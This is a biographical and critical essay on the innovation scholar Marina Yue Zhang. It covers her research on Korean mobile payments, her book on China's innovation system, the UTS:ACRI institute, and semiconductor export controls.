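# Marina Yue Zhang: career and research on innovation in China

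## Education, industry work and first research on mobile payments, to 2007

Marina Yue Zhang is a scholar of innovation who studies how Chinese firms develop new technology and what their progress means for other countries. She is an associate professor at the Australia-China Relations Institute (UTS:ACRI) at the University of Technology Sydney. Her subjects include semiconductors, biopharmaceuticals, clean energy and artificial intelligence. Governments now treat several of these as security as well as trade issues, which is probably the main reason people outside business schools read her work. She also writes for those readers directly, and her contributor page at the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, lists The National Interest, The Diplomat and The Conversation among her outlets. She came to the subject from biology and the technology industry, and her early research followed a Korean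 start-up that tried to sell mobile payments abroad and failed.

### From biology to the technology industry

Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in biological sciences at Peking University, and an MBA and a PhD at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, according to her staff profile at the University of Technology Sydney. Before her academic career, she worked for IBM and for Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telephone network equipment, and co-founded two technology start-ups in China, according to an author note from the bookseller Porchlight Books. No reliable source gives the dates of these degrees and jobs, the names of the start-ups or the title of her thesis.

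According to the author note in *China 2.0* (Zhang and Stening, January 2010), Zhang had more than 15 years' experience in management consulting and executive education, so her working life began by about 1995. She writes in the preface that she went back to live in China in 2007, after many years of study and work in the West. Until then she had done her early research on China largely as a visitor, going there every year for research projects and following the news online. The scale of the change still astonished her when she returned.

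In an article for the South China Morning Post, Zhang (2024) recalled starting her career at IBM in Greater China, when the company was "seamlessly operating across mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan". She wrote that many of its early executives there came from diverse backgrounds and brought advanced technology and management practices with them. IBM also helped its customers reorganise their work. She gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which IBM advised on Integrated Product Development, a project that made Huawei's development of new products much more efficient. She does not describe her own duties. The article responds to IBM's closure of two Chinese laboratories and warns of a technology split between the United States and China. Recalling an open and cooperative past sharpens the contrast, and the passage is better evidence of how Zhang sees that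 period than of what IBM was like to work for.

Zhang's two large employers each sold technology needed for mobile payments, which she went on to study. IBM sold computer systems to banks, and Ericsson sold networks to mobile operators.

### Innovation studies and Mark Dodgson

Zhang's research is in innovation studies, the study of how new technologies, products and business models arise, spread and change industries. Much of the field concerns what happens after an invention, when a firm has to finance the device, persuade other firms to support it and find customers who will change their habits.

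Zhang has long been interested in latecomer catch-up, in which firms or countries that enter an industry late close the gap with its leaders. Latecomers can license technology that others paid to develop and see which products have already sold, but they start at a distance from the most demanding customers and have little say over technical standards. Once a firm catches up, it has nobody left to copy. Korean companies working on mobile payments in the early 2000s were in roughly that position.

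The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dr. Marina Yue Zhang* lists network effects among her interests too. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. In payments, shoppers benefit from a payment phone only where shops have readers for it, and a shop benefits from a reader only if enough of its customers carry the phones. Suppose a reader costs a shop $200 a year and saves it ten cents on each phone payment. The shop needs 2,000 phone payments a year to break even, and it will not get them until many other shops have bought readers and given people a reason to carry the phone. Economists call the level of use beyond which growth sustains itself "critical mass", and a payment system that stays below it can fail even if the technology works.

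Her co-author in 2007, Mark Dodgson, was by then an established figure in the field. According to *Biography*, a page on his website, he completed a PhD at Imperial College London on innovation in small firms, then worked at the Science Policy Research Unit of the University of Sussex from 1985 to 1993, was professor of management at ANU from 1993 to 2002, and was professor of innovation studies at the University of Queensland from 2003 to 2021. At ANU he co-founded the National Graduate School of Management, which, according to his curriculum vitae, *Professor Mark Dodgson*, ran executive courses in Australia and China for international companies, including Ericsson. He founded an academic journal on innovation management in 1995 and edited it until 2016. After the mobile payments project, he and Zhang wrote a book on China's innovation system with David Gann.

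### *High-Tech Entrepreneurship in Asia*

In *High-Tech Entrepreneurship in Asia*, Zhang and Dodgson (2007) studied the new mobile payment industry in Korea and China. In 2002 Visa and SK Telecom, one of Korea's largest mobile operators, agreed to launch a system that let customers use their handsets as credit cards. The system, described in Finextra's *Visa and SK Telecom partner for infrared mobile payments*, combined a smart card built to EMV, the chip standard of Europay, MasterCard and Visa, with Infrared Financial Messaging, a standard for sending payment data by infrared light. Customers paid by beaming a secure signal from the phone, much as a remote control signals a television.

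Visa and SK Telecom faced competition from Harex InfoTech, a much smaller local firm. Harex had just started a similar service with KT Freetel and LG Telecom, the other two Korean operators, according to IT World Canada's *South Korea set to lead in cellphone payments*. IT World Canada also expected Korea to become the first country with a large-scale system linking credit cards to mobile phones.

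Small firms of this sort are the book's main subject. Zhang and Dodgson describe mobile payments as a convergence of financial and telecommunications services, and they ask how start-ups bridged the gap between banks, credit card companies and mobile operators. In a single purchase, the bank holds the customer's account, the card company has the agreements with shops, and the operator controls the phone and sends the monthly bill. These companies need one another, but each would like to control the relationship with the customer. A start-up with no customers of its own threatens none of them, so it can offer a technology that connects all three. But it is also in a weak position because it has no accounts, shops or subscribers to bargain with, and its product is worthless until much larger companies agree to use it.

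The publisher says the book covers Korea and China because they led the world in developing and spreading the technology. The trade press of 2002 supports this for Korea, but the claim is harder to accept for China. *Mobile payments in Japan, South Korea and China*, which compares business models in the three countries, treats the Japanese and South Korean markets as more mature and uses them to explore how China's might develop. Zhang and Dodgson may have found China more useful as a contrast than as a second leader. Their Korean chapter is 72 pages long and their Chinese chapter 46, and much of the illustration in the Chinese chapter concerns the setting: how the telecommunications industry was split up, how mobile subscriptions grew from 1998 to 2004, and how the payment company UMPay designed its service. That emphasis fits the three-country comparison's finding that regulation shaped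 both the structure of the industry and the links between its participants.

The book's theory deals with the same difficulty of getting started. New products usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the market fills. Zhang and Dodgson compare this with a "take-off" curve. They also use the chasm model, in which a product wins over enthusiasts and then stalls before it reaches ordinary buyers. Both ideas suit a product with network effects. Its adoption can stay low for years even if customers like it, so an investor cannot easily tell a slow start from a failure by looking at the early figures.

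Zhang and Dodgson used what they call "process-oriented case inquiry" and gave the method its own chapter. Management researchers more often measure features of many firms, such as age, funding and patents, and test which of these go with success. A process study covers very few firms and reconstructs events in order, including who made a decision, what they knew at the time and what followed. Zhang and Dodgson drew up a research protocol, a written plan for gathering the evidence, and set out Avaro's history as a table of milestones. The approach suits a new industry, where there are too few firms for statistics. It can also include companies that failed, which surveys of surviving firms miss.

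In *Methodological Challenges Confronted when Conducting Management Research in China*, published the same year, Stening and Zhang (2007) described where a study can go wrong, from choosing a researchable question to sampling, designing questionnaires and other instruments, collecting data and interpreting the results. They acknowledged that none of these problems is unique to China, but argued that several need special care there and that neglecting them could cast doubt on otherwise important findings. Much of this also applies to research on a Korean company, especially if it concludes by explaining events through culture.

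### The Avaro case

Avaro was a Korean mobile payments start-up. The book describes its business model, how it made decisions and the share structure of its holding company. Zhang and Dodgson also wrote an article about the firm, *A roasted duck can still fly away* (2007), published in the Journal of World Business. The title comes from a Chinese saying about losing something that seemed already won.

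The article is about rapid and early internationalisation, in which a young company goes abroad almost at once instead of growing at home first. Most firms have good reason to wait, since foreign markets are expensive and unfamiliar, but if a firm's product depends on network effects, a rival system may reach critical mass first.

Avaro seemed well placed to expand abroad quickly because it had developed and owned what the article calls "a critical standard in the emerging international mobile payments industry". A technical standard is a set of rules that lets equipment from different makers work together. Here, it would let a phone from one company pay through a terminal from another. The owner can license the standard, and each foreign company that adopts it makes it more attractive to the next. A small firm can therefore enter other countries without factories or a large sales force.

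Besides the standard, Zhang and Dodgson credit Avaro with supportive international networks, encouraging government policy, an attractive foreign market, opportunities to raise money and a home country rich in technology and business resources. Despite these advantages, its attempt to expand abroad failed. The subtitle of an earlier version of the paper, *A roasted duck can still fly away* (2006), also mentions the "loss of technological advantage", so Avaro lost its lead in technology too.

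The authors attribute the company's difficulties to many factors, especially national and cultural ones. Research on international entrepreneurship was a young field in 2007 and had drawn most of its examples from developed Western economies. They argue that it had not yet taken proper account of the peculiarities of technology products and markets, of national business systems and of lasting cultural influences. A national business system is the usual way in which firms in a country raise money, divide ownership and deal with one another and with the state. Habits that work well at home can become a handicap with foreign partners who expect something else. A rich home base may therefore help a start-up build its technology but leave it badly prepared to sell it. The 2006 subtitle mentions only "national culture" and the 2007 subtitle mentions "technology, nationality, culture", which suggests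 that the authors broadened their explanation between the two versions.

One company offers only limited support for this conclusion. Avaro failed despite having a strong standard, good networks, friendly policy and available money, which is evidence against the idea that these advantages are enough. But few researchers would claim that they guarantee success, and a single failure is compatible with the weaker claim that they improve the odds.

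The case is much weaker evidence that culture was to blame. The effects of culture can't be separated from those of Avaro's managers, owners, technology and market, because no other company matched Avaro in everything but nationality. Samsung and Hyundai also came from Korean culture, and they sold their products all over the world. Zhang and Dodgson could fairly reply that those were large, old groups and that their own argument concerns start-ups trying to expand quickly. Testing that reply would require comparing Avaro with other Korean start-ups that went abroad early, some of which succeeded, and with foreign start-ups that held a comparable standard.

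A rival explanation, which has little to do with Korea's culture, is that infrared phone payments did badly in Korea itself. According to *learning always* (2008), by the British payments consultancy Consult Hyperion, attention moved in 2004 from paying in shops to mobile banking and cash withdrawals. The banks took a "more reasonable" line on those services, and the operator was able to sign up several of them at once. Infrared payment in shops remained moribund until contactless technology arrived in 2006. SK Telecom's later contactless service reused shop readers from a failed infrared project, according to NFC Times' *South Korea*. If shops and customers at home were not taking to phone payments, a Korean supplier would have struggled to sell them abroad whatever its management culture.

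*The Market That Never Was*, a study of several cases in mobile payments, supports the same conclusion. It found that powerful firms from different industries had trouble agreeing on how the new market should work, because each was used to dominating its own. They settled on weak compromises and then put off investing, which made the market less likely to appear at all. A start-up that depended on such companies could run out of time even if it made no mistakes. This explanation and the cultural one can both be true, since a cultural misunderstanding matters more when the partners are already reluctant. But the broader pattern makes it hard to argue that national culture was the decisive cause of Avaro's failure. The best way to separate the two explanations is to trace the order of events carefully, as a process study does. Avaro was probably at fault if it lost foreign partners that were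 still investing in phone payments, but probably not if those partners were abandoning the technology altogether.

Neither publication drew wide attention among economists. EconPapers, an economics index that covers only part of the management literature, listed 14 citations of the Avaro article by March 2025 and four of the book by June. Two of the four works that IDEAS lists as citing *High-Tech Entrepreneurship in Asia* are Zhang's own: the Avaro article and a study of Chinese mobile payments that she published with Peter Williamson in 2021, when paying by phone was already routine in China.

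## University posts and the book on China's innovation system, 2007 to 2022

After Zhang returned to China in 2007, she broadened her research from single companies to the country's whole innovation system. She worked at universities in China and Australia during this period. Her main publication from these years, a 2021 book with Mark Dodgson and David Gann, explains the rise of Chinese technology by comparing it with biological evolution.

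### University posts and *China 2.0*

Before her current job, Zhang held academic posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney and Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne, according to the University of Technology Sydney. She was associate professor of innovation and entrepreneurship at Swinburne by December 2021. She gave the same title in May 2022 in *China's 'innovation machine'*, an article with Gann and Dodgson for The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Her biographies don't give dates or titles for the other two posts, but she probably took the Tsinghua post after moving back to China.

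Zhang's official biography credits her with three books: the 2007 study of mobile payments, the 2021 book and *China 2.0*, which she and Stening published with Wiley in 2010. *China 2.0* covers China's digital revolution, the collective power of the Chinese public and a business system that they call "gray". Zhang and Stening also asked, under the heading "Mountain Village Version", whether China could be truly innovative. "Mountain village" literally translates *shanzhai*, the Chinese word for copycat goods such as imitation phones. The management magazine strategy+business included the book among four about China in *Best Business Books 2010* (2010), in an essay critical of how many such books describe either a "good China" or a "bad China". By 2021 Zhang assumed that China could innovate and was asking how it did so.

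Between the two books she published management research on Chinese firms, according to the abstracts in ARDC's *ORCID Profile*. One 2018 paper examined design teams at two companies. Members who wanted to learn shared more of their knowledge, and this link was stronger under leaders who also wanted to learn. A 2020 paper covered 638 small and medium-sized firms in four industrial clusters in Tianjin, and compared "exploration", the search for new products and technologies, with "exploitation", the improvement of existing ones. Firms did best with a mixture of the two. The best mixture was closer to exploration for firms with more relationships inside their cluster, and closer to exploitation for firms with stronger relationships.

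Another paper from 2018 reviewed forecasts that a panel of China experts made in 2007 about the business environment of 2017. The panel was right on about two-thirds of the issues. The paper attributes the errors mainly to the global financial crisis and to Xi Jinping's appointment as president in 2013, and argues that the panel could not have anticipated the changes of direction that followed. That is a little generous, since the panel could have predicted a change of leader at about that time, though not its effects. The finding is also awkward for the 2021 book, because its outlook for Chinese innovation depends heavily on the decisions of the country's leaders.

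### Why mobile payments succeeded in China

Zhang and Peter Williamson, an honorary professor of international management at Cambridge Judge Business School, published *The emergence of multiplatform ecosystems* (2021) in the journal Technological Forecasting and Social Change. The paper is a longitudinal case study of how China built the world's largest mobile payments industry. Even before the Covid-19 pandemic, the Chinese system was 11 times the size of the American one by value, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Turning the tables* (2021), which summarises a separate article by Williamson and Zheng Liu.

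Much of the earlier theory concerns a single platform that connects different groups of users, as a card network connects shoppers and shops. Zhang and Williamson describe a "multiplatform ecosystem", in which several platforms, sometimes from different industries, create more value together than each could alone. For example, a payment service is more useful if its customers can use it to pay on a shopping site or send money to friends in a messaging app.

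They identify three bottlenecks that can keep such a system from reaching the mass market. Companies have to agree on a market architecture, meaning who does what and who earns what from each payment. Users have to change their habits. The new service also has to gain legitimacy, since a technology company that handles people's money needs regulators, banks and the public to accept it in that role.

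Zhang and Williamson argue that the lead firms played an important part in overcoming all three. These firms helped other businesses in the ecosystem develop, and the participants gradually accumulated what the authors call "ecosystem goods", which help the whole group create and capture value. Shoppers' habit of paying by phone is a plausible example, because other shops and services can benefit once one company has encouraged it.

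The QR code, a cheap square barcode that a phone camera can read, contributed a good deal to the change in habits. Alibaba's Alipay and Tencent's WeChat Pay adopted it in 2011. Cambridge Judge Business School notes that a shop taking QR payments needs no payment terminal. This makes critical mass much easier to reach. If each payment saves a shop ten cents, a one-dollar printed code pays for itself after ten payments, while a $200 reader takes 2,000.

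Avaro, the Korean start-up in Zhang's 2007 study, owned a technical standard but depended on larger companies for its customers, whereas Alibaba and Tencent already had enormous numbers of users from shopping and messaging. The two cases suggest that a company launching a payment system gains more from existing customers than from a standard, although they differ in many other ways, including the country, the decade and the phones people carried.

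A study of one success also cannot show which bottleneck mattered most, or how much Chinese conditions made all of them easier to overcome. According to *Different Evolutionary Paths Understanding the Chinese Platform Business Group Model* (2021), the large Chinese platform groups emerged amid cutthroat competition, weak intellectual property rights, fast growth in mobile internet use and weak infrastructure. Paying by phone is a bigger improvement on cash than on a card that already works well, so Chinese shoppers may have had more reason to switch than American ones, however skilfully the lead firms managed their partners.

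### The argument of *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine*

Oxford University Press published *Demystifying China's Innovation Machine: Chaotic Order*, by Zhang, Dodgson and Gann, in December 2021. The book treats all of China as an innovation ecosystem, which consists of the firms, investors, universities, users and government bodies whose interaction produces innovation. Gann is a civil engineer by training and a professor of innovation and entrepreneurship at Oxford.

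Zhang and her co-authors describe Chinese innovation as a system of hundreds of millions of interdependent parts, in which entrepreneurs experiment from below and officials adapt their policies in response. They argue that order emerges from these interactions without anyone designing it, and they reject the common view that an all-powerful government creates and controls innovation in China.

The process starts with many uncoordinated attempts. Zhang and colleagues compare new technologies, business models and ways of organising a company to genetic mutations, which are random, self-serving and at first isolated. Entrepreneurs make many of these attempts, but China used to have very few entrepreneurs. In the Mao era the government banned private enterprise as "walking on the road of capitalism", and even afterwards entrepreneurship ranked below public service and academic work. The book's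 case study of entrepreneurship is biopharmaceuticals, a young industry in which founders must combine technology, talent, capital and policy support. Reforms to capital markets brought in venture capital, while incubators, entrepreneurship courses and better access to research made it easier to start a company.

Customers then select among the results. The book's most detailed example is mobile payments, where companies tried out strategies, users endorsed some of the services and the government adjusted its rules. The authors call this pattern a zigzag, because entrepreneurs and policymakers keep reacting to each other. They also discuss Xiaomi, a maker of phones and other electronics, as an example of how digital businesses create and meet demand in China's highly varied markets. A product too specialised for a small country can still have millions of buyers there.

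Zhang and colleagues argue that China has progressed from the "world's factory" to the "world's workshop", where industry can turn complex designs into precise products at unmatched speed and scale once buyers have chosen what they want. Apple and Tesla began manufacturing there for this reason. Suppliers cluster in cities such as Shenzhen, Chengdu and Suzhou and make standardised, modular parts, so a manufacturer can replace one component or supplier without redesigning everything else. Shopping platforms such as Alibaba and Pinduoduo connect small manufacturers directly to consumers, which makes it practical to customise goods for a mass market.

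This also gives China a strong position in global value chains, in which the design, production and sale of a product are spread over several countries. A company that moves final assembly somewhere with lower wages may still buy its parts from China. Zhang and her co-authors therefore expect Chinese suppliers to benefit from some of the relocation that other observers see as a threat to them.

Government policy mainly follows the first innovations, to direct, support or correct them. The authors' example is the car industry, where established foreign carmakers had decades of experience with petrol engines that a latecomer would have struggled to match. Electric cars made much of that experience less valuable. Economists who study catch-up call such a moment a "window of opportunity", and the Chinese government used a range of policies to push carmakers to take advantage of it. The authors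 see officials constantly balancing state control against market forces, and central government against local. They trace this habit partly to Chinese culture, particularly its respect for hierarchy, tolerance of ambiguity and search for unity.

They acknowledge that China does too little basic research and depends on other countries for certain critical technologies, a problem they illustrate with Huawei, 5G and semiconductors. They recommend more basic research, especially by companies, but believe that the system's size and diversity make it self-correcting and that outside pressure can strengthen it.

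### Testing the comparison with evolution

The evolutionary account explains some successes better than state direction does. QR codes had existed for decades before two private companies found them useful for payments, and a government planner would have had little reason to back them. Evolution also needs competition, which was plentiful in China. According to *Different Evolutionary Paths Understanding the Chinese Platform Business Group Model*, the two Chinese platform giants competed directly in many sectors, whereas one or two firms came to dominate most segments of the American market and left little room for newcomers.

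But unlike mutations, entrepreneurs can see what is likely to be rewarded. When a government promises subsidies for electric cars, people found electric car companies. Zhang and her co-authors recognised this in The Conversation, where they wrote that the Chinese government may use its investments and policies to send signals to entrepreneurs and investors. The state therefore influences which innovations people attempt, so the variation is much less random than the comparison implies.

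The state also helps select which innovations survive. A driver who buys an electric car because a subsidy made it cheaper has chosen freely, but on terms that officials changed. In the book's final chapter, the authors accept that an innovation needs some protection while it first grows, and officials decide which innovations to protect.

Zhang and colleagues could answer that the state is part of the environment in which firms compete. They accept that policy matters when markets are immature or fail. The analogy would still hold, but it would be much less informative, because if "selection" includes the choices of ministries as well as customers, an evolutionary theory no longer predicts anything that a theory of state direction does not.

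The publisher's description, reproduced by the Norwegian bookseller Akademika, credits the book with "disproving the widely held view that government predominates in innovation". The book's evidence is not strong enough to disprove that view, because its case studies are of leading firms and industries, which would look much the same whether customers or a competent government had picked them. Failures are more revealing, especially those of companies with strong official support, and so are companies that did well without it.

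Sun and Cao (2023), in *The Political Economy of Science, Technology and Innovation in China*, study the government's side by mapping the links between the agencies that make innovation policy and tracking central government spending on research from 2011 to 2020. They find that research funding became more decentralised and varied, which made budgets harder to manage, and that the network of agencies had become partly self-organising. These findings do not suggest a single planner either, which supports Zhang and colleagues against the crudest version of state control. They also show that the state can play a large role amid considerable disorder, so disorder is not evidence that its role was small.

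### The restrictions of 2020 and 2021

Cases where customers and officials wanted different things are a better test, and the Chinese government's actions created several just before the book came out. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, which owns Alipay, two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 they fined Alibaba for abusing its market position, then barred companies from tutoring children in core school subjects for profit.

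Some of this fits the book's account of policy as correction. Zhang and colleagues had noted concerns about data safety and fair competition on the largest platforms. A company that controls both the payment system and the shopping site can stop better rivals from reaching customers. A regulator who then opens the platform allows market selection to resume. In their May 2022 article, Zhang and colleagues presented part of the regulation as an effort to keep competition fair by making digital firms share user data and consolidate basic services such as mobile payments.

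The tutoring ban is much harder to reconcile with the theory, because parents had chosen these companies in large numbers and the government removed most of the business anyway. Zhang and her co-authors wrote in The Conversation that both tutoring and financial technology were "seen to be misaligned with government goals", and that businesses' freedom might be declining. They did not rely on a defence that officials could have offered, that tutoring had become an arms race in which each family paid more only because others did. Economists would recognise that as a kind of market failure.

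The book does allow for this possibility, listing the return of central planning among the challenges to Chinese innovation and saying that the system works best where the market prevails. But this qualification weakens its claim that the system corrects itself. If the system needs pragmatic policy to function, and the government can abandon pragmatism at any time, then the most important correction has to come from the government. The experts in Zhang's 2018 paper were wrong partly because a new leader changed the direction of policy, and the 2021 book could prove wrong for the same reason.

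### Reviews and the May 2022 update

The book reached readers outside business schools. Kowarsch and Jeffries (2022) gave it a five-page review in the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management. S. J. Gabriel, writing in CHOICE, a review magazine for academic libraries, called it a "thorough, complex analysis of China's growing technological influence", a line the publisher uses to promote the book. Justin Yifu Lin, a former chief economist of the World Bank, endorsed it as resting on "solid empirical research", and Lee Howell, a former managing director of the World Economic Forum, also praised it. Publishers solicit such endorsements, which are therefore weak evidence of how far specialists accept the central argument.

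In their May 2022 article, Zhang, Gann and Dodgson were more worried than they had been in the book. They warned that tension with the West, together with China's large and sudden Covid lockdowns, could separate the country's innovation system from the rest of the world. They also looked more closely at how others measure Chinese innovation, which most indices do by quantity. China published a huge number of scientific papers but lagged far behind the United States in highly cited ones. It applied for more international patents than any other country, but those patents had lower scientific influence and potential commercial value. It trained the most graduates in science and engineering but still lacked top talent in fields such as AI and semiconductors.

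The authors explain that earlier policy aimed to catch up with technologies that already existed elsewhere. Developing new technologies requires long-term basic research and a research culture that tolerates failure. This is a significant concession because their evolutionary theory depends on many failed attempts. Chinese markets had produced many such failures among consumer businesses, but if laboratories punished failure, the evolutionary process would be weakest in the fields where China most needed original work.

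The article is more optimistic about manufacturing and medicine. By 2020 China had 11 of the World Economic Forum's "lighthouse factories" (model smart manufacturers), more than any other country. Relatively relaxed rules had drawn researchers and investors to China's biotechnology clusters. Researchers could also find many patients with even a rare disease, because the population was more than 1.4 billion.

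They were most concerned about technical standards. American sanctions had led China to invest vast sums in making its own semiconductors. The authors expected that if this effort succeeded, Chinese chips would probably follow different standards from existing ones. That would make Chinese and Western products less compatible, and the authors thought the split could spread to finance, trade and data.

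## Work on semiconductors and export controls at UTS:ACRI, from 2022

Semiconductors became one of Zhang's main subjects in 2022, when she moved from Swinburne to UTS:ACRI. She gave Swinburne as her employer in May of that year and UTS:ACRI in October. According to UTS:ACRI's *Annual Report 2022* (2024), she took a research post studying how innovation in advanced industries affects Australia's relations with China. She was still in the post in November 2026, according to UTS:ACRI's website. Her work on chips there is mainly short articles for policy readers, along with a long book chapter published in 2025.

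### The institute and the dispute over its independence

The University of Technology Sydney founded UTS:ACRI in 2014 to study the relationship between Australia and China. The institute polls Australians about China, publishes regular summaries of events, hosts ambassadors and politicians, and briefs government and industry. It is small, with eight staff and an income of A$1.4 million in 2022. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank that takes a much harder line on China, has an annual budget of A$14.3 million, according to an article by UTS:ACRI's director, James Laurenceson (2024).

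Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese property developer and a large donor to Australian political parties, gave A$1.8 million to set up UTS:ACRI and was its first chairman. Bob Carr, a former Australian foreign minister, was director from 2014 to 2019 (UTS, *Bob Carr*). Until 2016 the institute's stated aim was to promote "a positive and optimistic view of Australia-China relations", according to The New Daily's *The think tanks shaping Australia* (2019). Huang resigned as chairman over what he called "supposed Chinese influence" (quoted in The Examiner). In 2019 Australia cancelled his permanent residence on the advice of its security agencies.

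James Leibold, a China scholar at La Trobe University, told The New Daily that the institute had damaged its credibility beyond repair. John Fitzgerald of Swinburne said Carr habitually denied problems on the Chinese side and criticised Australians who saw any.

In a 2017 reply, UTS:ACRI called an earlier critique by Leibold "rife with erroneous claims". For example, it denied that Carr had chaired an event with China's propaganda minister. It also told The Conversation that the companies on its donors' council, 17 Australian and four linked to China, did not decide what it researched. Six people who had written papers for it told The New Daily that nobody had interfered with their work. One of them, Brendan Taylor of ANU, said that China would have objected to many of his findings.

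This testimony is good evidence against the charge that the institute shaped its authors' research, but it doesn't address Fitzgerald's complaint, which was about Carr's own commentary. Also, an institute that sets out to be optimistic has decided part of its conclusion in advance.

By the time Zhang arrived, Carr had left and Huang's money had run out. The university supplied 95% of the institute's income in 2022. The other A$75,819 came from five donors, including the state-owned China Construction Bank. Laurenceson says the institute's scholars have continuing appointments and contracts that guarantee academic freedom. The university has an interest in good relations with China because it earns fees from Chinese students, as do most large Australian universities.

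### Chips and the global value chain

Engineers design a chip's circuits with specialised software. A factory then uses light to print the pattern on silicon, a process called lithography, and etches away the unwanted material. Other plants package the chips, and manufacturers build them into phones or cars. Firms in different countries specialise in different steps, which makes chips a standard example of a global value chain.

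In *A 'moonshot' strategy* (October 2022), Zhang asked whether Australia could join the semiconductor supply chain. American and European firms held most of the design, research and intellectual property. Taiwan did 64% of the manufacturing, South Korea 16% and China 10%. Chinese companies were the largest customers, and built 35% of the world's chips into their products in 2021.

Zhang was responding to a proposal that Australian taxpayers invest A$1.5 billion in making chips at home, which she thought was a poor investment. The United States was spending US$53 billion to bring back chipmaking, and even there she expected high costs and a shortage of skilled workers. Engineers need years to reach the necessary precision, and chipmakers are slow to replace long-standing suppliers. Australia also lacks a large home market. She wrote that it would at best make older "trailing-edge" chips, and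 that China's share of that market was likely to grow quickly.

She did not expect politics to help much either. The US government was encouraging "friend-shoring", or moving supply chains to allied countries, but those countries had their own interests. South Korea, for example, sent 60% of its chip exports to China in 2021.

Her argument about resilience is less convincing. Zhang borrowed from ecology, as she had in the 2021 book, to argue that systems survive shocks by being diverse, agile and open, and that dividing the chip industry into political blocs would weaken these qualities. But the industry does 64% of its manufacturing on one island, so it is not very diverse now. By her own standard, new factories elsewhere could make the supply of chips safer as well as more expensive. Her economic case against an Australian factory holds either way.

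### Critical minerals and the "Silicon Curtain"

Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of specified goods or technology to foreign buyers. On July 3, 2023, China announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised semiconductors, solar cells, fibre optics and infrared equipment. Zhang (2023) described this as a "chokepoint strategy", in which a country exploits its control of something that a rival cannot easily replace. In a November 2022 article listed in UTS:ACRI's *Foreign affairs*, she had asked whether China would exploit its dominance in rare earths.

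China made 90% of the world's gallium products and 68% of its germanium products in 2022 but earned less than US$100 million from exporting them. By restricting exports, it could threaten industries worth far more at very little cost to itself. Zhang estimated that the United States and its allies might need more than US$20 billion to build an independent supply. Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminium, and China gets its germanium mainly from coal. China processes so much aluminium and coal that it can extract the metals cheaply.

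She also warned that China could wait until other countries had paid for new mines and refineries, then relax its controls. Buyers would probably return to the cheaper Chinese supplier, leaving the new plants without customers.

By 2024 Zhang was writing about such measures as part of a wider techno-nationalism, which treats technological strength as a matter of national power and security. In an article for East Asia Forum, Zhang, Dodgson and Gann (2024) proposed sorting technologies by the danger they pose. They accepted that semiconductors and AI need "more defensive policies" because of their military uses, but wanted to prioritise cooperation in renewable energy, public health and basic science. They suggested that Australia, which has close scientific ties to both powers, could host forums to decide which technologies need defensive policies and which should be open to cooperation.

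This is a sensible way to narrow the conflict, though many technologies would be hard to classify. Gallium, for example, is used in both solar cells and military electronics. A forum would have to judge particular uses and buyers, roughly as export licensing officials already do.

In her September 2024 article on IBM's retreat from China, Zhang warned that a "Silicon Curtain" could divide the world into an American and a Chinese sphere, each with its own supply chains and technical standards. She blamed both governments. American sanctions had accelerated the split, but China had been making it harder for foreign technology firms to operate there since at least 2010, when Google withdrew its search service. In 2014 China began its "de-IOE" campaign to replace products from IBM, Oracle and EMC in government and critical infrastructure.

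In an article for the Lowy Institute's Interpreter, Zhang (2025) considered what the split meant for Australia. The country mines many critical minerals but depends on China to process them, and a fall in lithium prices had already cast doubt on plans for Australian refineries. Joining American-led mineral partnerships could bring in investment but would also draw scrutiny from Beijing. She recommended careful diplomacy and a wider range of economic partners, but did not say which American requests Canberra should refuse.

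She also wrote that China accounts for about 65.6% of global semiconductor revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% in her 2022 article. *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* (Tiffert, 2023) gives a figure for 2021 that is close to the lower one. The discrepancy matters because she uses the higher figure to show how much American chipmakers would lose if cut off from China.

### The 2025 chapter on techno-geopolitical uncertainty

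Zhang's longest work on the subject is a chapter of nearly 40 pages in *Technology Rivalry Between the USA and China*, edited by Peter Chow. In it, Zhang (2025) examines American efforts to contain China's chip industry, the responses of the Chinese state and Chinese companies, and the consequences for other countries in the value chain.

The United States restricted the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, according to MP-IDSA's *US–China Tech Rivalry*. Much broader rules followed on October 7, 2022. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, these rules banned sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stopped Americans from supporting Chinese chip development, and covered foreign products made with American technology. The last provision gave Washington influence over factories in Taiwan and elsewhere.

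Zhang uses "techno-geopolitical uncertainty" to describe what happens when rapid innovation and strategic manoeuvring by governments interact, and international collaboration in technology becomes unpredictable. She did not coin the phrase. Luo and Van Assche's *The rise of techno-geopolitical uncertainty* had applied it in 2023 to the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidises domestic chip factories.

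A company facing a fixed 20% tariff can work out whether a sale is still profitable. Uncertainty prevents that calculation, because the company doesn't know whether the sale will be legal next year, or whether next year's technology will fall under this year's rule. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, faced this problem soon after the chapter appeared, and a Chinese customer planning a data centre could have been wrong three times in a year about which Nvidia chips it could buy. The Hudson Institute, which favours tighter controls, recounts that Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them in July, and approved the more powerful H200 in December.

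The Chinese government has relied mainly on funding, and in 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund. In *Can China achieve semiconductor self-sufficiency?*, Zhang (2023) put the fund's total investment at US$51 billion, less than the global industry spent on research and development in 2021 alone. By January 2025 the government was also encouraging industry associations to steer Chinese companies away from American chips.

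Companies responded by building capacity and replacing foreign tools. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, invested in four more factories from 2021. Huawei could no longer update its American design software and was reportedly developing its own. Start-ups entered almost every part of the supply chain. Even so, Zhang wrote in June 2023 that China was poorly prepared for self-sufficiency. Domestic suppliers met less than 5% of demand in most areas, about 10% in etching machines and under 1% in advanced lithography. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms held over 85% of the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.

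### The claim that restrictions speed self-reliance

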